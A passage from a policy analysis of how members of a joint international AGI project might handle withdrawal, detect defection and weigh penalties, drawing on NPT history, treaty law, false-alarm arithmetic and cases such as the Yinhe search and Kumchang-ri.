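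In *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (2020), Goldschmidt returned to the idea of settling the consequences in advance. He argued that members can't deny the right to leave but can discourage its use. The plan has made no progress. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Christopher Ford, who oversaw American nonproliferation policy until January 2021, blames several groups of states. He thinks Russia and China tolerate proliferation when it mainly troubles the United States. Many non-aligned countries consider the NPT unfair because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and they don't want to be locked into it. Even a narrower version of the plan, limited to states already found in violation, has not won them over.

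Ford would therefore rely on like-minded governments to declare in advance that they will act against a threatening exit. Each would also pass a law imposing sanctions on a state that leaves after violating the treaty. A joint AGI project would probably need something similar. If the United States or China were the member leaving, it could veto any Council measure against itself, and to follow Goldschmidt's declaration it would have to give up that veto just when it most wanted to use it. The countries that make chips and chip-making machines could write their own export cut-offs into law without going through the Council.

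### Taking back what membership provided

A state can join an agreement, collect the benefits and then leave with them. North Korea's inspection agreement lasted only as long as its NPT membership, so international inspections of its plants ended when it left. Goldschmidt notes that any other member could also leave and use previously inspected plants for weapons without breaking a treaty.

Governments have proposed requiring a country that withdraws to return what other countries supplied or keep it under inspection permanently. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, note that North Korea copied its main reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it largely with its own uranium. A duty to return foreign supplies would have recovered little of that programme. Goldschmidt adds that a government willing to expel inspectors is unlikely to sign a new inspection agreement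 afterwards. He wants suppliers to require an inspection agreement for each plant before they ship anything, because such agreements survive withdrawal.

In a joint AGI project, members would gain some things that they could return and others that they could not:

| What a member gained | Can the others recover it? | What they could arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, if the state gives them up, since inspectors can count them | Keep chips at shared sites, or build them to stop working without a renewed licence |
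| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Not reliably, since nobody can prove that the last copy is gone | Give members use of the model over a network, not copies |
| Research methods | No, since the researchers remember them | Limit what is shared, and interview researchers after an exit |

Model weights are the hardest case. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one small drive. A promise to delete it means little, so members would have to control access from the beginning. But a government may not want to depend on a model that others can switch off.

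The most detailed published exit clause for AI is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty is a version of the ban on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues propose. A leaving state must give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. It must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. The clause suits a ban better than a joint project, which would itself be producing the dangerous models that a ban is meant to prevent.

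A government angry enough to leave might refuse to surrender data centres worth billions of dollars. The clause would still be useful, because the state would remain bound by the treaty during the notice year, so refusing would be a breach. That would give the other members a legal basis to respond, which the notice alone would not.

### What the law allows

A countermeasure is an act, such as suspending a trade agreement, that would normally break an obligation but is lawful because it responds to another state's wrongful act. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies such rules, set out the conditions in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate, avoid the use of force, aim to make the other state comply, and end once that state does.

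A state that leaves by the agreed procedure has done nothing wrongful, so the others can't take countermeasures against it for leaving. They may still take unfriendly steps that break none of their own promises, such as ending aid or refusing to share research. *Crossing the Red Line*, by the political scientists Robinson, Diehl and Pack, explains that economic sanctions are lawful unless an existing agreement forbids them. Most countries have trade agreements that restrict export bans, but these agreements usually include a national security exception whose limits governments dispute. Robinson and colleagues also argue that a threat is less credible when carrying it out would be illegal, because the target may expect the other side to hold back.

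The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) governs the exit itself. A state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or with every member's consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally can't leave unless the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give 12 months' notice. Leaving ends a state's future duties under the treaty but doesn't cancel obligations or legal consequences that arose while it was a member. Members can also agree on different terms in the treaty itself. (The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.)

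Members who want a penalty for leaving should therefore write it into the agreement that every state signs. It could require a leaving state to forfeit a deposit, keep certain duties after its exit and accept a halt to chip deliveries. It could also require inspections throughout the notice period. A state that blocked them would then breach the agreement, and the others could respond with countermeasures.

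Even a well-written clause would not settle whether members could lawfully use force against a state that has left. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let them sabotage or, as a last resort, attack a dangerous AI project in such a state. The grounds would be credible evidence of forbidden work, not the exit itself. But the state could say that it no longer consents, and the members would then have to rely on self-defence. According to Robinson and colleagues, traditional law allows self-defence only in response to an armed attack, not to prevent a future one.

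### Would a price on leaving keep states out?

The main objection to exit penalties is that fewer states would join, and there is some historical evidence for this. Bunn and Timerbaev write that American negotiators of the 1963 test ban thought a right to withdraw was important for winning the Senate's consent, since China might soon test a weapon, as it did in 1964. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any country could leave a treaty that came to conflict with its supreme interests. The NPT, which lets members leave with only three months' notice, has 191 parties, and just one state has used its exit clause.

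The size of the penalty a state would accept depends partly on how likely it thinks it is to have to leave for a good reason. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a state, compared with staying out, and the state sees a 20% chance that it will have to leave for such a reason. If it leaves, it gets nothing from membership and pays a penalty P. Joining is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × P, so the state joins if P is below 40. A state that puts the chance at 50% joins only if P is below 10.

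In the earlier invented example, stopping a defector took a penalty above 10 at the start of its project and above 88 near the end. If the units are comparable, a penalty of 11 would stop the early defector but also deter the wary state from joining, and a penalty of 89 would deter both states. The members therefore cannot rely on a heavy exit penalty to stop a late defector, because few states would have joined.

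Some exits are also justified. Ford thinks it would be wrong to block every withdrawal from the NPT, and gives the example of a democracy facing invasion after its alliances have collapsed. A member of a joint AGI project might want to leave because another government had seized control of the laboratory, or because it thought the system unsafe. Ford also objects to changing the consequences of leaving after states have signed, but that objection doesn't apply to a new agreement that sets them out from the start.

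Members could reduce the problem by taking back benefits instead of adding penalties. A state that loses only what the project gave it ends up roughly where it would have been had it never joined, so this shouldn't put it off joining. It would still have lost time, because it closed its own frontier programme to take part. By Iklé's reasoning, taking back benefits is also a weak deterrent, because a state that cheats risks only what it gained.

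The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft avoids the objection in a harsher way, by denying non-members the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence. If outsiders face the same restrictions as states that leave, a state can't avoid them by refusing to join. But this works only if nearly all the chip suppliers are already members, and it can't bring in the United States or China, whose agreement the arrangement depends on.

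Continued inspection burdens a leaving state less than sanctions do, but the state may fear how inspectors will use their findings. According to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, the lawmakers cite attacks on nuclear sites among their reasons and claim that supervision served to identify targets. Members of an AI agreement would similarly give rivals a list of their data centres.

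Longer notice is the mildest reply, because it costs a state nothing unless it leaves, and then only delay. Consider a member with a large declared cluster on its territory that keeps the rules until its notice expires. On the earlier figures it then needs eight months to reach a decisive advantage, and the penalty takes six months to work. With no detection lag, the margin is the notice period plus eight months, less the time for deciding and punishing:

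| Notice period | Margin if members decide in two months | Margin if members decide in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| One day, as in 2003 | 0 | −7 months |
| Three months | +3 months | −4 months |
| Six months | +6 months | −1 month |
| Twelve months | +12 months | +5 months |

Only the 12-month period leaves time to spare for a slow coalition. Agreeing on the response beforehand would have much the same effect as lengthening the notice, since it removes most of the decision time. The figures hold only if the state waits until the notice expires to start training. Each month of secret training before then shortens the margin by a month.

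### Leaving without giving notice

A defector that plans to hide its work has little reason to give notice, and treating notice as a trigger may give it even less. Suppose members impose a penalty N on a state that announces its exit and a penalty S on one they catch leaving secretly, and they catch a secret defector with probability q. Considering only these penalties, a state does better to announce its exit if N is less than q × S. If members would catch one secret defector in three, S must be more than three times N for announcing to be the better choice. Even a mild exit rule would set a defector back, because the defector would have to hand over the chips it needs.

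A notice rule will therefore mostly affect honest leavers. Securing their chips and models is worthwhile, since they might change their plans later, but it would not by itself stop the states that members fear most. North Korea had already been cheating when it gave notice in 1993, and in 2003 it ignored the required three months' notice. Kirgis thought that its exit might still be valid, and that any state harmed by the short notice could claim compensation only in theory. An AI agreement could do better by keeping a state bound until its notice period ends, whatever it announces, and by punishing an unannounced exit more heavily than any other breach.

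Iran has stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) while limiting inspections and threatening to leave. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA in September 2025. Kommersant (2026) reported that by late November 2026, bills to withdraw were before Iran's parliament, which was ready to leave the NPT but was waiting for the country's leaders to decide. A trigger that required a formal notice would not have applied at any point in this period. Members of a joint AGI project could deal with the same tactic by treating a refusal of agreed inspections as a notice of withdrawal.

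## How often would an early trigger punish the innocent?

An early trigger would punish innocent members quite often if one early sign were enough to set it off. At the rates assumed below, a 12-member agreement would have a false alarm about every 20 months, and only about one alarm in four would be true. Members can raise that share by waiting for a second, independent sign, but they would then miss more defectors and lose time.

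### Why early signs mislead

An unreported cluster may be an ordinary commercial site whose owner didn't know it had to be registered, or the result of a filing error. A server commonly holds eight AI chips, so an official who enters the number of servers where the form asks for chips would report only 2,000 chips at a site that has 16,000.

Members may also disagree about what the rule covers. Suppose the reporting limit is 10,000 linked chips, and a firm runs 6,000 in each of two buildings five kilometres apart, joined by fibre. Its government counts two clusters under the limit, and a rival counts one over it. Both counts are reasonable unless the agreement defines "linked". Friedman's critique of Plan A, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that monitoring equipment doesn't remove such disputes, because the parties still have to trust each other's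 first declarations, the rules for classifying sites and the standard of evidence.

Chip purchases are just as ambiguous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which Washington notices China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that Beijing is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. A government may also buy chips before deciding how to use them, just as India began separating plutonium long before it decided to build an explosive.

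### Counting true and false alarms

Suppose an agreement has 12 members, each with a 2% chance of defecting in a given year. The trigger has a hit rate of 80%, meaning that it fires in time on 80% of real defections. It also fires on 5% of the members that are keeping the agreement. These rates are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works:

- Members defect 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 times a year, and the trigger catches 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.192 of these.
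- The other 11.76 members are innocent, and they set off 0.05 × 11.76 = 0.588 false alarms a year.
- The share of alarms that are true is 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.588), or about 25%.

A trigger that clears 95% of innocent members would still raise more false alarms than true ones, even if it caught most defectors, because there are 49 innocent members for every defector. An innocent member also faces the risk of a false alarm every year, so over ten years it has a 40% chance of at least one.

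The share of true alarms depends heavily on how often members defect:

| Yearly chance that a member defects | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.54 | 64% |
| 2% | 0.19 | 0.59 | 25% |
| 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3% |

If the agreement works and the threat of punishment cuts defection to 0.2% a year, nearly every remaining alarm will be false. Members will notice and may stop punishing, which would remove the threat that kept defection rare.

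### When a second sign helps

Members could require two signs before they act, such as an unlisted site with a large power supply and a shortfall in the same country's chip count. If each sign has the same error rates as before and the two are independent, both appear in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of defections but in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of innocent cases. There would then be 0.15 true alarms a year and 0.03 false ones, so 84% of alarms would be true. A false alarm would occur about once every 34 years on average.

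They would also miss 36% of defections instead of 20%, and the second sign takes time to appear. In the earlier example, a construction trigger left a margin of eight months if the data centre took 12 months to build, and no margin if it took four. If the second sign came three months after the first, those margins would fall to five months and minus three months.

The 84% also depends on the signs being independent, and they often won't be. An analyst who has seen a suspicious building will look harder at that country's customs records and find more oddities. Two governments may also report the same informant's tip. Before the 2003 Iraq war, American claims about mobile germ laboratories rested heavily on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whose story appeared in dozens of separate intelligence reports.

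The next table keeps the hit rate at 64% and changes only how often a second false sign accompanies the first:

| Chance that the second sign is false too, once the first one is | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.03 | 84% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.29 | 34% |

If the second sign always accompanies the first, it adds nothing, and one alarm in four is true, as before. Real defectors would probably also show both signs together more often than chance predicts, which would improve these shares a little. Members should choose signs that come from different sources and have different innocent explanations. A heat reading and a power reading from the same building both rise when a lawful cloud business is busy, so the two together are hardly better than one.

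### False alarms weaken deterrence

Gan's model leaves out false alarms, but in practice they weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

Let h be the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate, P the penalty and G the gain from defecting. A state that defects expects G − hP. A state that keeps the agreement expects −fP, since the others will sometimes punish it by mistake. Keeping the agreement is the better choice if −fP ≥ G − hP, which rearranges to

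(h − f) × P ≥ G.

With a penalty of 10 and a gain of 3, the results are:

| Trigger | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | (h − f) × P | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 80% | 5% | 7.5 | Yes |
| Two independent signs | 64% | 0.25% | 6.4 | Yes |
| A poor trigger | 50% | 30% | 2.0 | No |

The poor trigger catches half of all defectors. Without false alarms that would be enough, because a defector would expect to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5. The trigger fails because it punishes honest members so often that staying honest offers little protection. Raising the penalty to 15 would bring the difference between a defector's and an honest member's expected losses up to 3.0, just enough to deter. But each honest member would then expect to lose 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 a year to false alarms, more than it could gain by defecting, and might reasonably prefer to leave.

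Requiring a second sign does little to weaken deterrence against a member with a gain of 3. If the gain is 7, however, only the one-sign trigger deters. A more accurate trigger may therefore fail to deter the most tempted members, who are the rule's main targets.

### When to act on a doubtful alarm

Once an alarm has gone off, members have to decide whether to punish on evidence that may be wrong. Let p be the chance that the accused state is guilty, B the benefit of stopping a real defector, and C the cost of punishing an innocent state. Punishing is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, which is positive when

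p > C / (B + C).

If B is 30 and C is 10, members should act when the chance of guilt is above 25%. After an alarm from the one-sign trigger, that chance is 24.6%, just below the threshold. After an alarm from two independent signs, it is well above. If the penalty would stop only half of real defectors, B falls to 15 and the threshold rises to 40%. Mild steps need much less evidence. If members only hold back chip deliveries for a month, and the harm of wrongly doing so lowers C to 2, a 6% chance of guilt is enough, as long as the step is equally likely to stop a defector. If the response is a war that does ten times as much harm as stopping a defector does good, they should be at least 91% sure.

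The rule compares punishing now with never punishing, but members who still have time can do better than either. With eight months left, they could spend two on an inspection that settles whether the suspected member is innocent, which they would not have time for if the margin were zero.

Governments that regard a rival's decisive advantage as a catastrophe will put B very high. If B is 990 and C is 10, the threshold is 1%, so they would punish even when an alarm is 97% likely to be false. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes similar reasoning among American analysts of Soviet forces, who leaned towards the most plausible worst case because an underestimate could bring defeat, while they believed an overestimate would bring only over-insurance. It also criticises them for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans were partly a reaction to what others did. In an AI agreement, C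 also covers more than over-insurance, because a member punished while innocent may decide that the agreement no longer protects it.

Nobody can observe p directly, and officials tend to be too sure of their estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found this overconfidence in a study of about 2,000 national security officials, though two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. Members should also start from the base rate, because an official who looks only at a convincing satellite image may put the chance of guilt at 80% even if only a quarter of equally convincing images turn out to show a defector.

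### How accurate have nuclear warnings been?

The best evidence on real error rates comes from American estimates of which countries would seek nuclear weapons. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined almost 200 assessments from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct. Accuracy improved sharply around 1960. The counts below are worked back from percentages in the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*:

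| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a weapons effort, correctly | 14 | 43 |
| Predicted a weapons effort, wrongly (false alarm) | 18 | 8 |
| Predicted none, correctly | 7 | 92 |
| Predicted none, wrongly (miss) | 4 | 13 |
| Hit rate | 78% | 77% |
| False-alarm rate | 72% | 8% |

The analysts caught about the same share of real cases in both periods, and nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. This made their warnings much more useful. With a penalty of 10, the deterrence condition gives 0.6 for the earlier rates and 6.9 for the later ones. The early analysts were also overconfident. Of the 14 events they treated as certain in 1957–58, only six happened, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s.

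The study credits the improvement to learning from early failures. Its appendix rules out some other explanations, including the new spy satellites, which mostly watched countries other than those where estimates improved. A similar estimate from 1974 was right 89% of the time, so the gain seems to have lasted.

The later rates are encouragingly close to the 80% and 5% assumed earlier. But 84% of the alarms in the 1960s were true partly because more than a third of the assessments concerned countries that did make an effort. With the same skill and 12 members who each had a 2% chance of defecting, about one alarm in six would be true. Many of the assessments also concerned allies that Washington knew well, such as West Germany and Japan. The same countries appear repeatedly, so there were fewer independent tests than assessments.

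*Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's *Misestimation* (2014), covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch's *Weapons grade* puts Montgomery's count at nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran, which leaves seven that were underestimates or correct. Montgomery blamed existing policy for many of the errors. He argued, for example, that American warnings about a North Korean enrichment programme grew more ominous as relations worsened.

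These counts are limited evidence about false alarms, for two reasons. All 16 states were listed because people thought they had pursued a weapon, so an overestimate usually exaggerated a real programme's progress rather than accusing an innocent state. Some verdicts also changed with time. Koch's 2010 article called the warning about North Korean enrichment dubious, but that November North Korea showed the former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker a hall full of centrifuges.

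Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher writing for Good Authority, found the opposite pattern. He calculated that American and British estimates in the Cold War were right well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Continental European services were wrong about half the time. The findings differ partly because Montgomery and Mount classified each national programme once, while Bollfrass scored individual estimates, many of which must have been easy to get right.

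Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for countries with large civilian nuclear industries and for programmes that relied on imports. Most members of a joint AGI project would have both a large civilian AI industry and imported chips. Estimates were more accurate where international inspections were stricter, which favours the joint project. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, finds that agencies did not usually inflate the danger unless they expected an arms race. Members of a joint AGI project would expect one, so their estimates may lean towards false alarms. More information about a country's intentions did not necessarily improve accuracy.

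### The search of the Yinhe

In late July 1993 American intelligence reported that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) excerpts an oral history in which an American official remembers thinking that this was "solid gold intelligence". The report went to the White House in the president's daily briefing. The national security adviser, Anthony Lake, had run out of patience with China and insisted on acting.

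According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, American officials named the chemicals as thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride. American planes and warships followed the Chinese ship, and diplomats spent days persuading Gulf governments to let it dock. Saudi officials then led a search of its 600 containers at the port of Dammam, and the State Department admitted the searchers had found no evidence of the chemicals.

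The search did not end the argument. The South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search* reported that China's state shipping line wanted $12.93 million in damages and a public apology, and that American officials claimed the crew might have dumped the cargo at sea. The line's directors called that "absolutely impossible". An accuser can nearly always say that the evidence was moved, so members of an AI agreement would have to decide beforehand which inspection findings would clear a state.

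A false alarm need not end cooperation, though. Months later, officials in Saudi Arabia searched another ship with cargo from China and this time found banned chemicals. The Los Angeles Times article *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China* notes that there was no confrontation between Washington and Beijing.

### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri. A new reactor would have broken the 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium programme. The Federation of American Scientists records one claim that elite engineers, electric wiring and a dam for storing water proved that the site was nuclear, but all three would be useful at almost any large underground works. Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, argued in *North Korea's Underground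 Construction* that American intelligence staff had deliberately leaked the suspicion to influence policy. He had seen on visits that the country put facilities underground for many purposes, and he urged Washington to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

North Korea first demanded $300 million for access. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, it settled for food and later received 600,000 tons, worth about the same amount, though Washington insisted that its food aid was humanitarian. A team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999, five months after talks about it began. According to the official findings, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the team measured and filmed all the underground areas. It found nearly complete tunnels, almost all of them bare rock, and no sign that anybody had ever installed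 equipment. The United States concluded that the site did not break the agreement "at present".

That verdict was limited because the visit came early. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), State Department spokesman James Rubin said construction had not reached the stage at which any relevant equipment would be expected. The empty tunnels could therefore have had an innocent purpose or been meant for a reactor that North Korea had not yet begun to install. An inspector visiting a half-built data centre would have the same difficulty, because a hall without chips looks the same whatever its owner plans to run in it.

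Repeat visits partly solved the problem. Rubin said in a U.S. State Department briefing that a visit provided information and that the prospect of another one deterred misuse of the site. A second team found the site unchanged in May 2000. Critics still pointed out that North Korea could convert it later. In February 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security listed a probable high-explosive test site at Kumchang-ni, another spelling of the name, though the shared name doesn't establish that the tests take place in the same tunnels.

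### Iraq, where a miss led to a false alarm

International inspectors and Western intelligence services missed a large Iraqi nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s and discovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the shock convinced many observers that Iraq had been within months of a bomb. Washington suspected throughout the 1990s that Iraq was hiding something again, and fear of being too late next time was a key reason for the 2003 invasion. The invading forces found no active nuclear weapons programme.

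Hymans thinks officials had misread the earlier case too. After nearly a decade and about a billion dollars, Iraq had made only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Officials can therefore learn the wrong lesson from an error. American analysts became more careful after overpredicting proliferation in the 1950s, but the failure to find Iraq's programme made officials readier to believe the next alarm.

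Iraq also had a reason to look guilty. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* notes that its government probably misled American analysts by obscuring its weapons programmes to deter Iran. A member of a joint AGI project might similarly hint at hidden computing power to discourage a neighbour, and other members could mistake the bluff for defection. Inspectors returned to Iraq for the four months before the invasion and found no revived nuclear programme, but the American government did not accept their findings. By the threshold above, a response as harmful as an invasion needed far better evidence than it had.

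### How members might react to repeated alarms

Members may stop believing alarms. With the one-sign trigger, there is a 43% chance that the first three alarms are all false, and a coalition would probably ignore the fourth after that. Members can reduce this risk by treating an alarm as grounds for an inspection, not as a finding of guilt, and by publicly recording how each one turned out. After the Yinhe search, the Los Angeles Times argued in *An 'Oops' Episode, but a Correct Policy* (1993) that one embarrassment should not end American efforts to stop such shipments. But members may also use disbelief as an excuse for not acting. A CIA review found that inadequate intelligence was not the problem in cases such as Pakistan, where other priorities came first, so better alarms would not have helped.

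Falsely accused members may start hiding lawful work. After a mistaken alarm brings inspectors into its military computing centre, a government might split the next centre into small unmarked buildings. Real covert projects would be harder to pick out, so the trigger would miss more of them and accuse more innocent states. The remedy is to reward openness. If the yearly false-alarm rate is 1% for members that declare all their sites and 10% for secretive ones, then with a penalty of 10, openness lowers a member's expected penalty by 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 a year. The agreement could let a state declare that a military site exists, and how much power it uses, without revealing what it does there. It could also compensate members for mistaken penalties, which would give the others a reason to check carefully before punishing.

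Members may also manipulate the evidence. A state could leak a misleading satellite image of a rival's data centre, or release only the part of a customs record that looks bad. AI Frontiers also expects states to spread disinformation that understates their own progress, to avoid sabotage.

To limit this, members could let one government's intelligence open an inquiry but never justify punishment by itself. Inspectors would have to confirm the claim with evidence they collected themselves. After studying the nuclear estimates, Montgomery made a similar main recommendation, to keep intelligence work separate from policymaking. Members could also penalise a state that knowingly submits false evidence, but not one that makes an honest mistake, because governments that feared a penalty for being wrong would withhold real warnings.

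## Could early punishment cause the race or war it is meant to prevent?

It could, and the risk depends mostly on what the punishment is. Members who threaten to sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres might start a war. Cutting off chip deliveries is much less likely to do so, although an American oil embargo helped cause Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Even a mild penalty can backfire if it leads a defector to hide its work better or finish it faster. A heavy penalty for a small breach can also backfire, because a state that has already incurred it has little reason to avoid larger breaches.

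### Hiding better and finishing faster

A state that knows which step sets off the punishment will plan around that step. If other members watch for sites that draw 140 megawatts, a defector can put the same chips in 30 buildings that draw less than five megawatts each. The others will take longer to notice, but the defector's project will also slow down, because chips in separate buildings exchange data slowly. An early trigger still helps if hiding delays the project more than it delays detection. If dispersal adds six months to the project and five to the detection lag, the others have one more month to respond.

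A defector may speed up once the others have found its site. In the earlier example of a 12-month build, they notice the site in month four, which leaves them eight months to respond. If the defector then builds three times as fast, the pace of the quickest frontier data centre so far, it finishes the remaining construction in under three months. A coalition that took nine months to decide would then be more than six months late instead of one.

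Rushing would also make the defector's system more dangerous. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. A government racing to finish before sanctions took effect would probably skip more tests than a company racing to release a product.

Whether a defector hurries or stops also depends on whether the other members promise to lift the penalty if it stops, which Nicholas Miller says sanctions need. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the penalty is 11 and carrying on with a young project is worth 10. If the other members would keep the penalty in place even after the defector stopped, it would lose 11 either way and could recover 10 by carrying on.

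### When a small breach costs as much as a large one

Marginal deterrence means setting penalties so that an offender has a reason to commit the smaller offence instead of the larger one. The economist George Stigler, who named the idea in 1970, observed that a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. A precursor trigger easily creates this problem because it applies to minor steps, which members who fear another member gaining a decisive advantage will want to punish harshly.

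Suppose a government wants a hidden cluster for military work, which is worth 12 to it. Using the cluster for a forbidden training run as well would raise the gain to 16. The other members have a 50% chance of catching it in either case, and the heaviest penalty they can impose is 20. The table compares a rule that imposes the maximum for both breaches with one that imposes only 8 for the cluster (all figures are invented):

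| The government's choice | Gain | Net result if both breaches cost 20 | Net result if the cluster costs 8 and the run costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide a cluster but train nothing forbidden | 12 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Hide a cluster and run the forbidden training | 16 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 16 − 10 = 6 |

If every violation carries the maximum penalty, the government does best by going all the way, because once it has decided to hide a cluster, going further adds no penalty. If hiding a cluster carries a lighter penalty, the government stops there. Going further would add an expected penalty of 6 (a 0.5 chance of being caught times an extra penalty of 12), which exceeds the extra gain of 4.

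However, the lighter penalty makes building a hidden cluster more attractive, and a finished cluster shortens breakout time. In the earlier example, a state that already has the chips needs eight months instead of 20 to reach a decisive advantage. Members who punish undeclared clusters lightly would have to be confident that they would quickly notice when somebody starts training on one.

### Why a rival might strike first

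A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an attack that a state believes is about to happen. Preventive attacks are puzzling because war harms both sides, so both should prefer some settlement to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon offered an explanation in 1995, which Robert Powell developed in 2006. They describe a commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become much stronger can't commit itself to honouring today's settlement once it has the power to demand more.

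For example, suppose two states, A and B, are dividing benefits worth 100, of which 10 come this year and 90 later. A has a 60% chance of winning a war today. The winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so war now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A. If A waits, B will finish a powerful AI system and A's chance of winning will fall to 20%. B will then have no reason to give A more than A could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 8. Even if B hands over all of this year's 10, A gets only 18 by waiting, so it attacks.

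War gives A 50 and B 30, so both would do better with any split that gave A between 50 and 70 of the 100. B would promise A 55, but A knows that B could break the promise a year later. A smaller shift in power would not cause a war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 56%, waiting would be worth slightly more to A than the 50 it would get from war.

A trigger that punishes early steps toward leaving can prevent a war or cause one, depending on whether the sanctions work. If they stop member B's project early, member A's prospects don't fall and it has no reason to attack. But if they fail, A has learned from the alarm that the shift in power has begun, and it may conclude that it must fight now or not at all. This is an argument against triggers whose penalties members don't expect to work.

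In Fearon's and Powell's basic account, power shifts without any state choosing it, but Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in 2014 that most rapid shifts happen because a state chooses to arm. If others can see that choice perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and there is peace. If they can't, a state may hope to finish arming in secret before its rivals can stop it. Knowing this, its rivals may attack on suspicion, and will sometimes attack a state that isn't arming at all. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. Their argument favours inspections and declared sites, which make war on suspicion less likely, but it also suggests that triggering punishment on poor evidence could encourage such wars.

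Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in papers published in 2012 and 2016, modelled when a state that observes a rival's weapons programme only imperfectly will go to war. It generally fights only when it believes the programme is close to success. Before then, it does better to wait, because the programme may fail or slow down and there will still be time to attack. So a threat of war over the first building site would be hard to believe, which may tempt a state to begin. A penalty less harmful to those imposing it is more believable at that stage, and members who used one early might never reach the point at which Bas and Coe expect a war.

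Leaders' beliefs about the size of the shift matter as well as its actual size. In a more recent essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that the chance of AGI giving one state a decisive military lead is too small to justify preemptive attacks. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, thinks stability depends less on how fast AI advances than on what leaders expect from it. If Mueller is right, a government could start a preventive war over a lead that Fearon considers too unlikely to justify one. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may have no interest in attacking American AI projects, since they might expect to copy the technology and put it to better use.

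Sanctions can put the same pressure on the state they target. In July 1941, after Japan moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, and by August Japan could no longer buy American oil, which had been most of its supply. Its navy had stocks for perhaps two years. Japanese leaders concluded that their position would only get worse, and attacked in December. Several historians believe President Roosevelt had intended a partial restriction, which officials made total by refusing to release the money for any purchase. The attack had other causes, above all Japan's war in China, but the embargo gave Japan a reason to act before its oil ran out.

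A government cut off from new AI chips could face a similar deadline, because its existing chips would wear out and fall behind. Mueller uses Japan in 1941 as an example of a state driven to war by desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel the same way. He argues that a state deciding whether to attack compares attacking with its current situation. Other members can improve that situation, for example by promising to resume chip deliveries and access to the shared model once inspectors confirm that the forbidden work has stopped. An ordinary AI company has had no such reason to fear ruin, and most sanctions don't lead to war, so the Japanese case is best read as a warning about total embargoes on governments that see no way to get them lifted.

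### Deterring rivals with threats of sabotage

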